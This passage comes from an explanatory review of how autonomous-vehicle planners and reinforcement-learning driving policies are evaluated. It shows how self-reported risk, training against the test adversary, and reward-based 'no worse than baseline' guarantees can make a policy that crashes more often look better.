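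A planner's own risk estimate is another metric that should not be used to evaluate it, because a planner that underestimates risk could look safe until it crashes. In the nuPlan comparison, all five planners penalised collision probability with the same formula. In the on-ramp test, the three that relied too heavily on other drivers giving way still collided in 15% to 25% of runs, because their predictions underestimated the risk.

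Training against the test itself raises a similar problem. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* compared IGCARL with other methods using the kind of adversary IGCARL had trained against. IGCARL did best under strong interference, but when the adversary could change each input by at most 0.01, it completed 96.0% of turns and SAC 99.2%. Part of IGCARL's lead may therefore come from practice with this adversary. The study also measured how much small input changes altered each policy's actions. Among the existing methods, TD3 looked the most stable by that measure, yet it completed hardly any turns against the adversary.

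Some methods guarantee that a learned policy will be no worse than an older one, but this guarantee is also only as good as the measure used to compare them. *Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2023) tests one such method on an unprotected left turn. The method trains several networks on different samples of the same data. The learned policy takes control only if the networks' average estimate of the value of its action is at least as high as for the baseline policy's action, and if enough of the networks agree. Otherwise the baseline policy drives. This protects the AV in situations that the training data cover poorly.

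But "no worse" here means no lower in expected reward. The reward used by Leng and colleagues gives 100 points for finishing and subtracts 50 for a collision. If a timeout scores zero, a baseline that completes 90% of turns and crashes in 1% earns 89.5 points on average, while a learned policy that completes 97% and crashes in 3% earns 95.5. Under this reward, Zhou and colleagues' method would correctly select the learned policy, although that policy crashes three times as often.
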